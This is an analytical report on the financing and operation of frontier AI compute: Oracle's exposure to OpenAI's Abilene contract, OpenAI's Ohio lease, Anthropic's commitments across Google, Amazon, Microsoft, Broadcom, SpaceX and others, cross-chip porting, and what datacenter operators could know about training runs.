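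The people who financed the buildings face the same risk indirectly. They rely on rent from Oracle, which is much older and larger than OpenAI, but Oracle's ability to pay that rent now depends partly on OpenAI. OpenAI's credit therefore supports the whole site, including the parts owned by companies that have no contract with it.

That credit looked weak from the beginning. Parisi (2025), in *OpenAI Signs $300 Billion Cloud Computing Deal with Oracle*, compared the contract's price with OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion a year and noted that Oracle was relying on a small number of large customers. The contract would cost an average of six times that revenue each year. Within a week of the jump in Oracle's stock, Nolan (2025), in *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'*, reported renewed fears of a bubble. OpenAI later promised $250 billion to Microsoft and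 $138 billion to Amazon, bringing the total for the three companies to $688 billion, spread over different periods.

Oracle has raised money by selling shares as well as borrowing. According to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), a Russian report on the financing, Oracle set out to raise $40 billion in the fiscal year that began in June 2026. It had sold $20 billion of shares by the end of the first quarter, and in November it sold another $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of debt. Shares made up three-quarters of the total. Oracle doesn't have to repay shareholders, so they absorb the first losses if OpenAI falls short. The new debt carries interest of 7% to 8.5%, or $700 million to $850 million a year.

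Investors were still uneasy. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) describes weeks of questions about whether Oracle could afford the construction, during a wider fall in share prices. Oracle responded on November 20, one minute after the New York markets closed, in the same statement that mentioned Astra. It wrote that it had secured "all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Dina notes that Oracle did not say which reports it meant. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

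The funding includes vendor financing, in which an equipment supplier lends the buyer money or lets it pay later. Oracle presented this plan at an investor day on October 28, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle was still holding further talks with vendors in November, but said it could deliver without them.

Oracle's answer addresses how it will fund construction, but the company could still lose heavily if OpenAI can't afford the rent. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, until the half-year starting in December 2027, the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. It is aiming for more than $30 billion in the following fiscal year. Those forecasts assume that OpenAI will by then be paying tens of billions of dollars a year.

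The debt also gives Oracle a reason not to stop a training run, although on paper it is the outside company best placed to do so. If Oracle shut down OpenAI's machines over a safety concern, it could lose the revenue it needs to pay its creditors, and OpenAI might sue. Losing OpenAI would be harder for Oracle than losing one customer would be for an operator with a hundred small ones, so Oracle would probably act only under a clear legal order or in an emergency that threatened its own systems.

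### The dropped expansion and Shackelford

Fortune (2025) reported in September 2025 that Oracle and OpenAI would expand Abilene by 600 megawatts on a neighboring site. The expansion was announced alongside new projects elsewhere in Texas and in New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. It made up less than a tenth of the nearly seven gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners had planned at that point, and the two companies later dropped it. By April 2026 OpenAI reported that it had passed its goal of securing ten gigawatts in the United States, more than three of them in the previous 90 days. "Securing" capacity means having a contract or a plan for it, and most of those gigawatts were not yet running.

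The change matters more for training, because capacity at another campus is harder to use in the same job. At the average of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 600 megawatts would have powered about 240,000 more chips next to the existing cluster. Without them, OpenAI's largest concentration of Oracle chips will stay about the same size until Oracle replaces the current chips with newer ones, and OpenAI will have to add further capacity at other sites.

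Shackelford, which Oracle calls its "next gigawatt-scale campus", is the closest to opening. Oracle said in its November statement that the site had all its permits and that it expected the handover of racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, within weeks. If that schedule holds, OpenAI could start work there around the beginning of 2027, when the $300 billion contract is due to start. Oracle uses "our" for both campuses, but it also does so for Abilene, where other companies own the land and the building, so the word is weak evidence that Oracle owns Shackelford.

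Oracle's record with permits and racks may not hold at every other site. ServerNews lists one report that gas supply problems will delay Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI, and another that work has begun on a gigawatt campus in Michigan. Oracle's cloud service would presumably give it a position at these sites similar to the one it has at Abilene.

### A 20-year lease in Ohio

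*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 for a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and datacenter developer, will own and operate the campus. It also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, with construction continuing through 2032.

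A building and its power supply can last twenty years, but several generations of chips will become obsolete in that time. Huang described the site as long-lived infrastructure in which OpenAI could keep installing new generations of Nvidia hardware. By signing for the shell, OpenAI is betting that it will still need gigawatts of computing in the 2040s, whichever chips are best by then.

A landlord would ordinarily hesitate to build on that scale for a tenant with OpenAI's finances, so Nvidia is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts and might extend that support to the whole campus. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Deutscher, Nvidia has also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant can be found. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion. For example, if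 the contract valued the finished site at $100 billion and the best offer was $60 billion, Nvidia would pay the remaining $40 billion.

Nvidia gains a customer for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. But OpenAI is most likely to abandon the lease if demand for AI computing collapses, so Nvidia would probably have to pay out on the guarantee when its own chip sales were falling and other tenants were scarce.

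| Role | Abilene | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Lancium and Crusoe | SB Energy |
| Building | Crusoe and its investors | SB Energy |
| Chips | Oracle | Owner not disclosed; Nvidia hardware |
| Running the servers | Oracle | Not disclosed; probably OpenAI or a contractor |
| Who bears the loss if OpenAI stops paying | Oracle first | Nvidia, up to a limit, for at least part of the site |
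| First capacity | June 2025 | 2028 |

### What changes when the developer leases the campus

A cloud customer rents computers that another company has installed, connected and kept running, while a datacenter tenant leases space, electricity and cooling and has to arrange the computers itself. A cloud operator like Oracle can therefore learn more about its customer's computing than an ordinary datacenter landlord can. The operator can track and isolate one customer's chips, but the landlord has little more than electricity readings and delivery records.

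A landlord would learn something about OpenAI's training from the electricity meter. A hundred thousand chips at 2.5 kilowatts each draw about 250 megawatts, and a large training run tends to keep them working in step for weeks. But on a campus of several gigawatts, that load could be a fraction of the total, and the landlord would struggle to distinguish it from a busy period for inference. Judging whether OpenAI had crossed a given number of FLOP would be even harder, because the landlord wouldn't know which type of chip was in use or how well the software was using it.

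This comparison depends on what SB Energy will "operate". Deutscher's report does not make clear whether this includes the servers or only the buildings, power and cooling, which a datacenter landlord normally runs. Huang's description of OpenAI deploying the hardware fits the narrower meaning. If SB Energy managed the servers, its role in Ohio would be much closer to Oracle's at Abilene, and the lease would change the financing more than the oversight.

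Some arrangements fall between the two. ServerNews reports that Oracle's contracted backlog grew by $26 billion in its latest quarter, and that in the great majority of contracts customers pay in advance, bring their own hardware or otherwise spare Oracle further capital spending. A customer that brings its own chips to Oracle's cloud owns them but still relies on Oracle to run them. Oracle could disconnect those machines but couldn't give them to another customer when the contract ended. ServerNews does not say whether any of these contracts are OpenAI's.

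OpenAI has business reasons to want more control. Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in August 2026 that direct control helps where closer integration can improve the whole system, and that OpenAI works with partners where they let it move faster. She also wanted to preserve a credible choice of providers to keep prices down. A leased campus serves both purposes, because OpenAI could fit the building to its own chips and networks and would no longer pay a cloud company's margin on every hour of computing. However, it would take on more of the risk that the machines stand idle.

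If OpenAI runs its own servers in Ohio, oversight will be harder because no independent company will know what the cluster is doing. Only OpenAI will have a detailed record of how much computing a run used, unless the lease, a lender or a law requires it to share one. Nvidia might have asked for reports on the site in return for its guarantee, but neither company has said so, and a guarantor would mainly want to know whether the rent was being paid.

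OpenAI has accepted outside checks on Project Camellia, a datacenter development in Georgia. Friar says an independent auditor will report publicly each year on the project's commitments, which include paying its own energy and infrastructure costs and saving water. Such an audit can show how much electricity a campus used, but the auditor would need access to the servers' records to determine what OpenAI had trained with it.

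## Anthropic: one model on several makers' chips

OpenAI trained its recent leading models on Nvidia chips at a campus with one operator, whereas Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. Anthropic's contracts for these chips became public through the registration statement that US law required it to file before selling shares. It published the statement on October 26, 2026, and amendments on November 2 and November 10. These documents give a good picture of what Anthropic owes its suppliers, but much less information about whose machines do its training.

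### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It owes them at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | What could reduce or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
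| Google and others (later TPUs) | Estimated $125–150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Less capacity, lower prices or unmet deployment conditions |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | A breach, or capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| Broadcom | Probably most of $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Terms not public |
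| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years | Nscale fails to find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Not public | Lambda fails to lease a building |
| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs | Not public | The companies don't meet terms on price, financing and capacity |

The Google and Amazon contracts require Anthropic to pay the difference if it uses less than a minimum amount of services. If Anthropic had used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic may be able to move work from one cloud to another at short notice, but it saves nothing if the move leaves it below a minimum.

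*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel the parts of Microsoft's capacity that never arrive. A cloud provider that cut off a lawful, paid-for training run without a contractual reason would risk committing such a breach and losing a customer that owes it tens of billions of dollars.

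Broadcom, the chip designer, leases equipment to Anthropic. The rent on Anthropic's five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, excluding interest (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most or all of that is probably for Broadcom's equipment, since the Broadcom leases run for five years (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

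Anthropic also buys computing from neoclouds. Nscale, a London company, will supply it from a campus in West Virginia under a $45 billion deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Anthropic also signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, then a seven-month-old startup. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, sees the Volta deal as a sign that Anthropic now buys computing the way an investor hedges. Its deal with CoreWeave is smaller, at a reported $6.8 billion.

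Anthropic can pay its near-term commitments. According to Sean, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. Its ability to pay in later years is harder to judge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short.

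### Why the published totals differ

Reporters and analysts have published totals for Anthropic's contracts ranging from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ because they cover different sets of contracts and because Anthropic kept signing new ones while the filing was under way.

| Total | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade with six partners | Confidential draft |
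| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals plus the estimate for later TPUs | October 26 filing |
| About $800 billion | Probably purchases, leases and later additions together | October 26 filing |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases as of September 30, plus those signed since | November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | November 10 amendment |

The lowest figure comes from a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, carried in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The next lowest is Forlini's. She dates the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's figures. By its count, Anthropic had about $105 billion of commitments at the end of 2025, with $54.6 billion in fixed or minimum purchases and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started. Most of the $417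 billion must therefore date from 2026.

By June 30, 2026, those two categories had grown to $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion. Anthropic then added about $245 billion in new or amended agreements. The three sums come to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that they overlap, so the commitments in the October filing total less than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, probably got "roughly $800b" this way. Downing (2026) uses the same round number in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

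Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in a week later with $895.4 billion, the first sum the company calculated itself. Substantially all of it is for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Google's minimum alone rose by $6.8 billion during that week. It is unclear whether the total includes the later TPUs, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. If it doesn't, the full sum is more than $1 trillion.

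The newest total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. So about half of the money is for a period in which none of today's chips will still be competitive. The total is also a poor guide to how much training Anthropic could do, because it covers buildings and electricity as well as chips, and because a dollar will buy far more FLOP in 2040 than it does now.

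### The $213.8 billion that depends on other companies

Almost a quarter of the $895.4 billion may never be spent. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the November 2 amendment, in which Anthropic said $213.8 billion was in arrangements that one side can already terminate or that cannot begin until certain conditions are met. These may include the supplier getting financing, a building or a regulator's approval.

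Lambda's contract has such a condition. Lambda must lease a datacenter to house the chips it rents out, and if it fails to secure the lease, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends. The analyst Nick Patience wrote on November 19 that Lambda had missed its deadline and that Anthropic could terminate. Anthropic may still prefer to wait, since it is short of computing and a late datacenter could be better than none.

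Nscale's condition is financing, which it has promised its "best efforts" to obtain, meaning it must try but doesn't guarantee success. Lenders to a young company usually want to see a large customer under contract before they pay for chips. Anthropic's signature therefore helps Nscale raise the money, and the condition protects Anthropic if lenders still refuse. Nvidia, which has backed several neoclouds, has become more cautious. According to Patience, it said in November that it would support a neocloud only once that company had its own financing and had capacity running.

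AMD's agreement with Anthropic is for up to two gigawatts of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (July 2026). The November amendment added "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms" to the agreement's conditions. The companies seem to have agreed on the deal's general direction before they fully agreed on price.

Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional sum by the end of September 2027, so a failure at Lambda or Nscale would have little effect on its computing in the coming year but could have a large effect in 2028. The other $681.6 billion isn't entirely firm either. It appears to include the SpaceX contracts, which either party can cancel in 2027. At full delivery, two months of payments under those contracts would exceed $4.3 billion, which suggests they aren't part of the conditional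 sum.

Conditions like these also make it hard for an outsider to predict where Anthropic will train its models. A regulator who read the filing in November 2026 could list the companies that might host a large cluster in 2028, but some of those companies do not yet have a building for one.

### What has to change from chip to chip

A trained model consists of its weights and a description of the calculations to perform with them. Engineers can copy both to any chip with enough memory, but they can't simply copy the software that makes those calculations run fast on a particular kind of hardware.

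Engineers write most of a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates it into instructions for one type of chip. Google's compiler for TPUs is XLA, Amazon's toolkit for Trainium is Neuron, and Nvidia's and AMD's platforms are CUDA and ROCm, respectively. The compiler's version of the most time-consuming steps is often too slow, so engineers write those steps by hand as small programs called kernels.

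A kernel has to suit the chip's layout. An Nvidia datacenter GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, each with some fast memory of its own, and the kernel must keep them all busy. TPUs and Trainium chips rely on a few large units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and the software must set in advance which data will be in the memory beside them. If such a unit takes blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, a matrix 8,192 numbers wide divides into exactly 64 blocks across, but a matrix 8,200 wide needs a 65th that is nearly empty and takes as long as a full one. Dimensions that are efficient on one chip can therefore waste time on another. When engineers move a kernel to a different chip, they choose new block sizes, rearrange the data in memory and change the order of the steps.

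They also have to divide the model differently, because the networks differ. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, every GPU can reach every other at the same high speed. Google links thousands of TPUs into one "pod", in which each chip connects directly to only a few neighbors. A division that requires every chip to send data to every other works well in the rack, but in the pod much of that traffic would have to pass through other chips.

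The chips also differ in the number formats they support. All four kinds can use bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but support varies for the smaller formats that make inference cheaper. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs support a 4-bit format called NVFP4, in which each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. To serve the same model on a chip without NVFP4, engineers must convert the weights to another format and check that the model's answers are as good.

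Even in a shared format, two chips can get slightly different results from the same weights, because they may add numbers in a different order, which changes how the results round. Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. A chip that adds 1 to 256 twice ends at 256, because each sum rounds back down, while a chip that adds the two 1s first gets 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a wider format, which makes such errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a tiny difference in the probabilities can occasionally change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer.

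All of this is harder for training than for inference. Besides the calculation that leads from question to answer, which is all that inference needs, engineers must adapt the steps that update the weights and the system that saves and restores the job. A mistake in training can also end up in the weights, while one in inference spoils some answers until engineers fix it. Patrick Moorhead, a chip analyst, told Business Insider that switching between chips remains difficult, especially in training, and that only the largest AI companies have the resources for it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026) summarizes the interview in Chinese.

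### What the orchestration layer decides

Anthropic treats the computing from all its suppliers as a single pool. Its own software, which it calls an orchestration layer, assigns work to chips according to price, performance and the needs of the task. Forlini quotes Anthropic as saying the layer took "years of significant investment to build".

When customers' requests surge on a weekday morning, the software could assign them to the chips that currently produce answers most cheaply and leave the rest for research experiments. At night, it could assign more chips to generating attempts for reinforcement learning. But it can assign a job only to chips for which engineers have already written a fast and accurate version of that job. Anthropic probably decides months ahead where to put a large pre-training run, since the run needs a particular cluster for weeks and engineers must tune the code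 for it.

According to the filing, Anthropic uses all four kinds of chip both to train Claude and to serve it. Individual models may not have trained on all four, and a single run may never have combined them. Anthropic might train one model on Trainium and the next on TPUs, or use one kind of chip for pre-training and another for reinforcement learning. AMD's share is probably small so far, because the two-gigawatt deal dates from July and still has conditions. Anthropic has called Amazon its "training partner", which suggests that a good part of the training runs on Trainium, but it apparently has not disclosed which chips it used to train each of its recent models.

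According to the accounts, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing reports that most of this went to research and development and that, by Anthropic's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

Amazon can count the Trainium chips that Anthropic keeps busy and Google can count the TPUs in its cloud, but neither has the other's figures. Only Anthropic, whose software assigns the jobs, can add them up. An outsider who wanted to know the size of OpenAI's Astra run could have asked Oracle, but for Claude would first have to find out which supplier to ask.

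### Three faults in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In September, Anthropic published an account tracing the problem to three infrastructure faults that had overlapped in time.

The earliest fault was in the routing of requests and did not come from any one kind of chip. From August 5, a few requests for the Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers changed how they balanced traffic between servers, and the share began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, as InfoQ (2025) reports.

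The other two came from TPUs. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind Claude's API. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault was a hidden error in the XLA compiler. To choose the next token, a server first picks out the most probable candidates. Anthropic used an approximate method for this because it is faster and normally misses only unlikely candidates. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time, so different parts of the program could produce different results for which token was most probable. An earlier workaround had hidden a deeper error in the approximate method. When Anthropic's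 engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround in late August, that error began to cause wrong choices. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, although it was slightly slower.

The overlap made the faults hard to find. Users of different models on different platforms saw different symptoms, and many saw none, so the complaints did not point to one cause. The compiler error also appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as turning on debugging tools. Anthropic's routine quality tests missed much of the damage because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed a problem.

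The episode is better evidence that using several kinds of chip slows the search for errors than that it causes them. A company that used only TPUs could have had all three faults, but engineers who use several kinds of chip have to compare several versions of the same model and check each repair on every platform. The faults also matter for anyone who tests Claude for safety or quality, because testing the model through one cloud means testing the weights together with that cloud's chips, compiler and settings. The same weights may behave a little differently elsewhere.

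### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and competitors

Anthropic tells investors it accepts this complexity for three reasons. It can get more computing, depend less on any one supplier, and match each task to suitable hardware. The shortage of computing makes the first reason persuasive. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies that use Claude said that rate limits or similar caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

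Running short of computing is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, and attributed the change mainly to the short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that computing cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

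Moorhead expects Nvidia to lose some control over prices, because a customer that can move work between four kinds of chip has much more bargaining power. That seems right for inference but is less clear for training, which he says is the hardest work to move, and Anthropic still spends billions of dollars on Nvidia hardware.

Bargaining with Google, Amazon and Microsoft is more delicate, because each of them sells Anthropic computing, owns shares in it, uses its models and competes with it. Their cloud marketplaces also accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned that these companies could put their own need for computing first, and that they may learn about its business and computing requirements in ways that "could inform their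 competitive strategies".

Some of the suppliers' financing depends directly on the supply of computing. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement from March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon bought $5.0 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Zinner also describes $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans from Amazon. When the loans fall due, Amazon may deduct the repayment from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. The contracts limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, though each company can waive its own limit.

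Anthropic's warning about what suppliers may learn supports the view that an operator could monitor training. An operator could estimate a run's size from chip counts and running times, but the same data can help a competitor guess when the next model will arrive. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to hide as much as it can from its cloud providers. Like Oracle, these providers would lose money by halting a run, and they would also lose money as investors in Anthropic and sellers of Claude. But they also compete with Anthropic and might gain from delaying it, so Anthropic would have grounds to suspect their motives.

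### Anthropic Direct

To reduce its dependence on these companies, Anthropic started a program it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated datacenters that other companies run for it. The program grew out of a plan, announced in November 2025, to spend $50 billion on sites in Texas and New York with the neocloud Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major datacenter project that Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud partners. The program's first datacenter began operating in 2026.

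The main idea is to secure a building before choosing the chips for it. A datacenter and its power supply take years to arrange, while Anthropic buys computing only 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If it secures the site first, it can wait to see how much demand there is and which chip is the best value. A building that it leases today could hold TPUs, GPUs or Trainium when it opens, if the cooling and power suit them. Anthropic also plans to replace its costly short-term computing with this capacity as the sites open.

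Anthropic will own little of this infrastructure. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. In August it joined Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, in setting up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop sites and lease them to Anthropic for long periods. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus (Macquarie, 2026). The chips can have a separate owner. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Broadcom has separately offered Anthropic a credit line for its rent, and Forlini puts Broadcom's potential financing at $42 billion.

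Anthropic has more flexibility with chips than with sites. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of the power and datacenter contracts run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. In some, Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use, and it pays the full, uncapped cost of gas for on-site power plants. A five-year chip lease would end long before such a contract, so if Anthropic's growth stalls, it could give up the chips but still have to pay for the power.

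The change matters for oversight mainly because it affects who operates the chips. Google operates the TPUs that Anthropic uses in Google's cloud. If Anthropic leases the same kind of chip through Broadcom and puts it in a dedicated building, Google may know how many chips went there but has no routine way to tell what they are used for. Theseus, as the landlord, would know little more.

The company that runs the servers would know much more. The filing names a Fluidstack subsidiary as a provider of datacenter development and operations, though it is unclear how far this extends to running the servers. If Fluidstack controls them, it could isolate a cluster much as Oracle can at Abilene. But it would be working for Anthropic at a site with no other customers, so it would have little reason to keep its own record of what Anthropic trains there. If Anthropic's own staff control the servers,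 no outside company would have such a record. The same may be true at OpenAI's Ohio campus.

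## Capacity rented from a rival developer

Anthropic rented much of its new computing in 2026 from SpaceX, which trains competing models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite business, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. The purchase included the chatbot Grok and Colossus, the clusters in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built to train Grok. Three months later SpaceX began renting the clusters to Anthropic as a cloud service. SpaceX owns the GPUs and runs the servers, as Oracle does at Abilene, but unlike Oracle it also has its own models to train.

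### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

Colossus 1, the older site, dates from 2024 and has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than Grok needed. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX also had technical reasons to rent out the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays linking Colossus 1 to its other datacenters and that the chips at the sites did not match. Both problems are serious for a single large training run but matter much less for inference.

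Anthropic badly needed more computing capacity for inference. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for ten. Customers were running into usage limits. SpaceX could hand over all of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts, within a month, whereas a new campus takes years to build.

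### How the contract grew

The first deal covered only Colossus 1. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its stock-market filing that the agreements also covered capacity at Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The two companies expanded the arrangement several times after that.

| Document | Monthly fee | Total | When either side may first give notice |
|---|---|---|---|
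| SpaceX's filing, May 20, 2026 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion, to May 2029 | No initial period given |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 12 | $1.25 billion | $43.75–46.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's draft filing, reported in September | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic's public filing, October 26 | About $3.1 billion once everything is delivered | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

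The September figure comes from Reuters, as cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Most of the other figures come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. Anthropic expected to receive the last of the capacity in December 2026.

The June prospectus also gave a chip count, about 325,000 GPUs, which makes it possible to work out a price:

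- $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 = about $3,850 per GPU per month
- $3,850 ÷ 730 hours = about $5.30 per GPU-hour

That is nearly 40% more than the roughly $3.80 an hour OpenAI will pay Oracle. The gap for comparable chips is probably wider, because many of the chips at Colossus 1 are older than those Oracle will install. Anthropic was paying for chips that were already housed and powered, and for a contract it could leave.

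### Ninety days' notice

Either company can end the agreements for any reason with 90 days' notice. In late May, after reports of a three-year deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX had agreed only to "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", as quoted by Gizmodo. Read literally, that would give Anthropic the capacity for at least 270 days. The prospectus described three months followed by 90 days' notice, for a total of 180 days. Campbell reports in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that SpaceX added the guaranteed period only after Musk's posts.

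The short term was SpaceX's idea. Musk promised a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that if computing became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point", as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX also relied on the exit clause when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not published the contract. A US company that sells shares must publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX's lawyers replied that a contract either side could end in 90 days was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement", and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". The agreements remain unpublished, so everything known about them comes from summaries that one party or the other wrote.

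### What a notice in January 2027 would end

A notice in January would end only one of the two agreements. Anthropic's filing gives the month in which each non-cancelable period ends, but not the day, so the earliest that capacity under that agreement could end is between April 1 and May 1. A notice on the other agreement in March would take effect between May 30 and June 29. Anthropic could therefore have no SpaceX capacity by the middle of 2027. Even if it had paid the full $3.1 billion every month since May 2026, it would have spent about $43 billion by then, just over a third of the $120.5 billion maximum.

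Anthropic has not disclosed how the $3.1 billion is split between the agreements. If the agreement that opens in January is the original deal at its original size, the notice would remove $1.25 billion a month and roughly 325,000 GPUs, or about 40% of the SpaceX total by price. The amendments may have changed that split.

Losing both would be seriously damaging. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to all other suppliers at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, an average of $3.8 billion a month. At full delivery, SpaceX would account for about 45% of the combined bill. Its share of the computing is smaller because each unit costs more. No other single supplier's average monthly bill comes close. Google's minimum, spread evenly over its contract, is about $1.4 billion a month.

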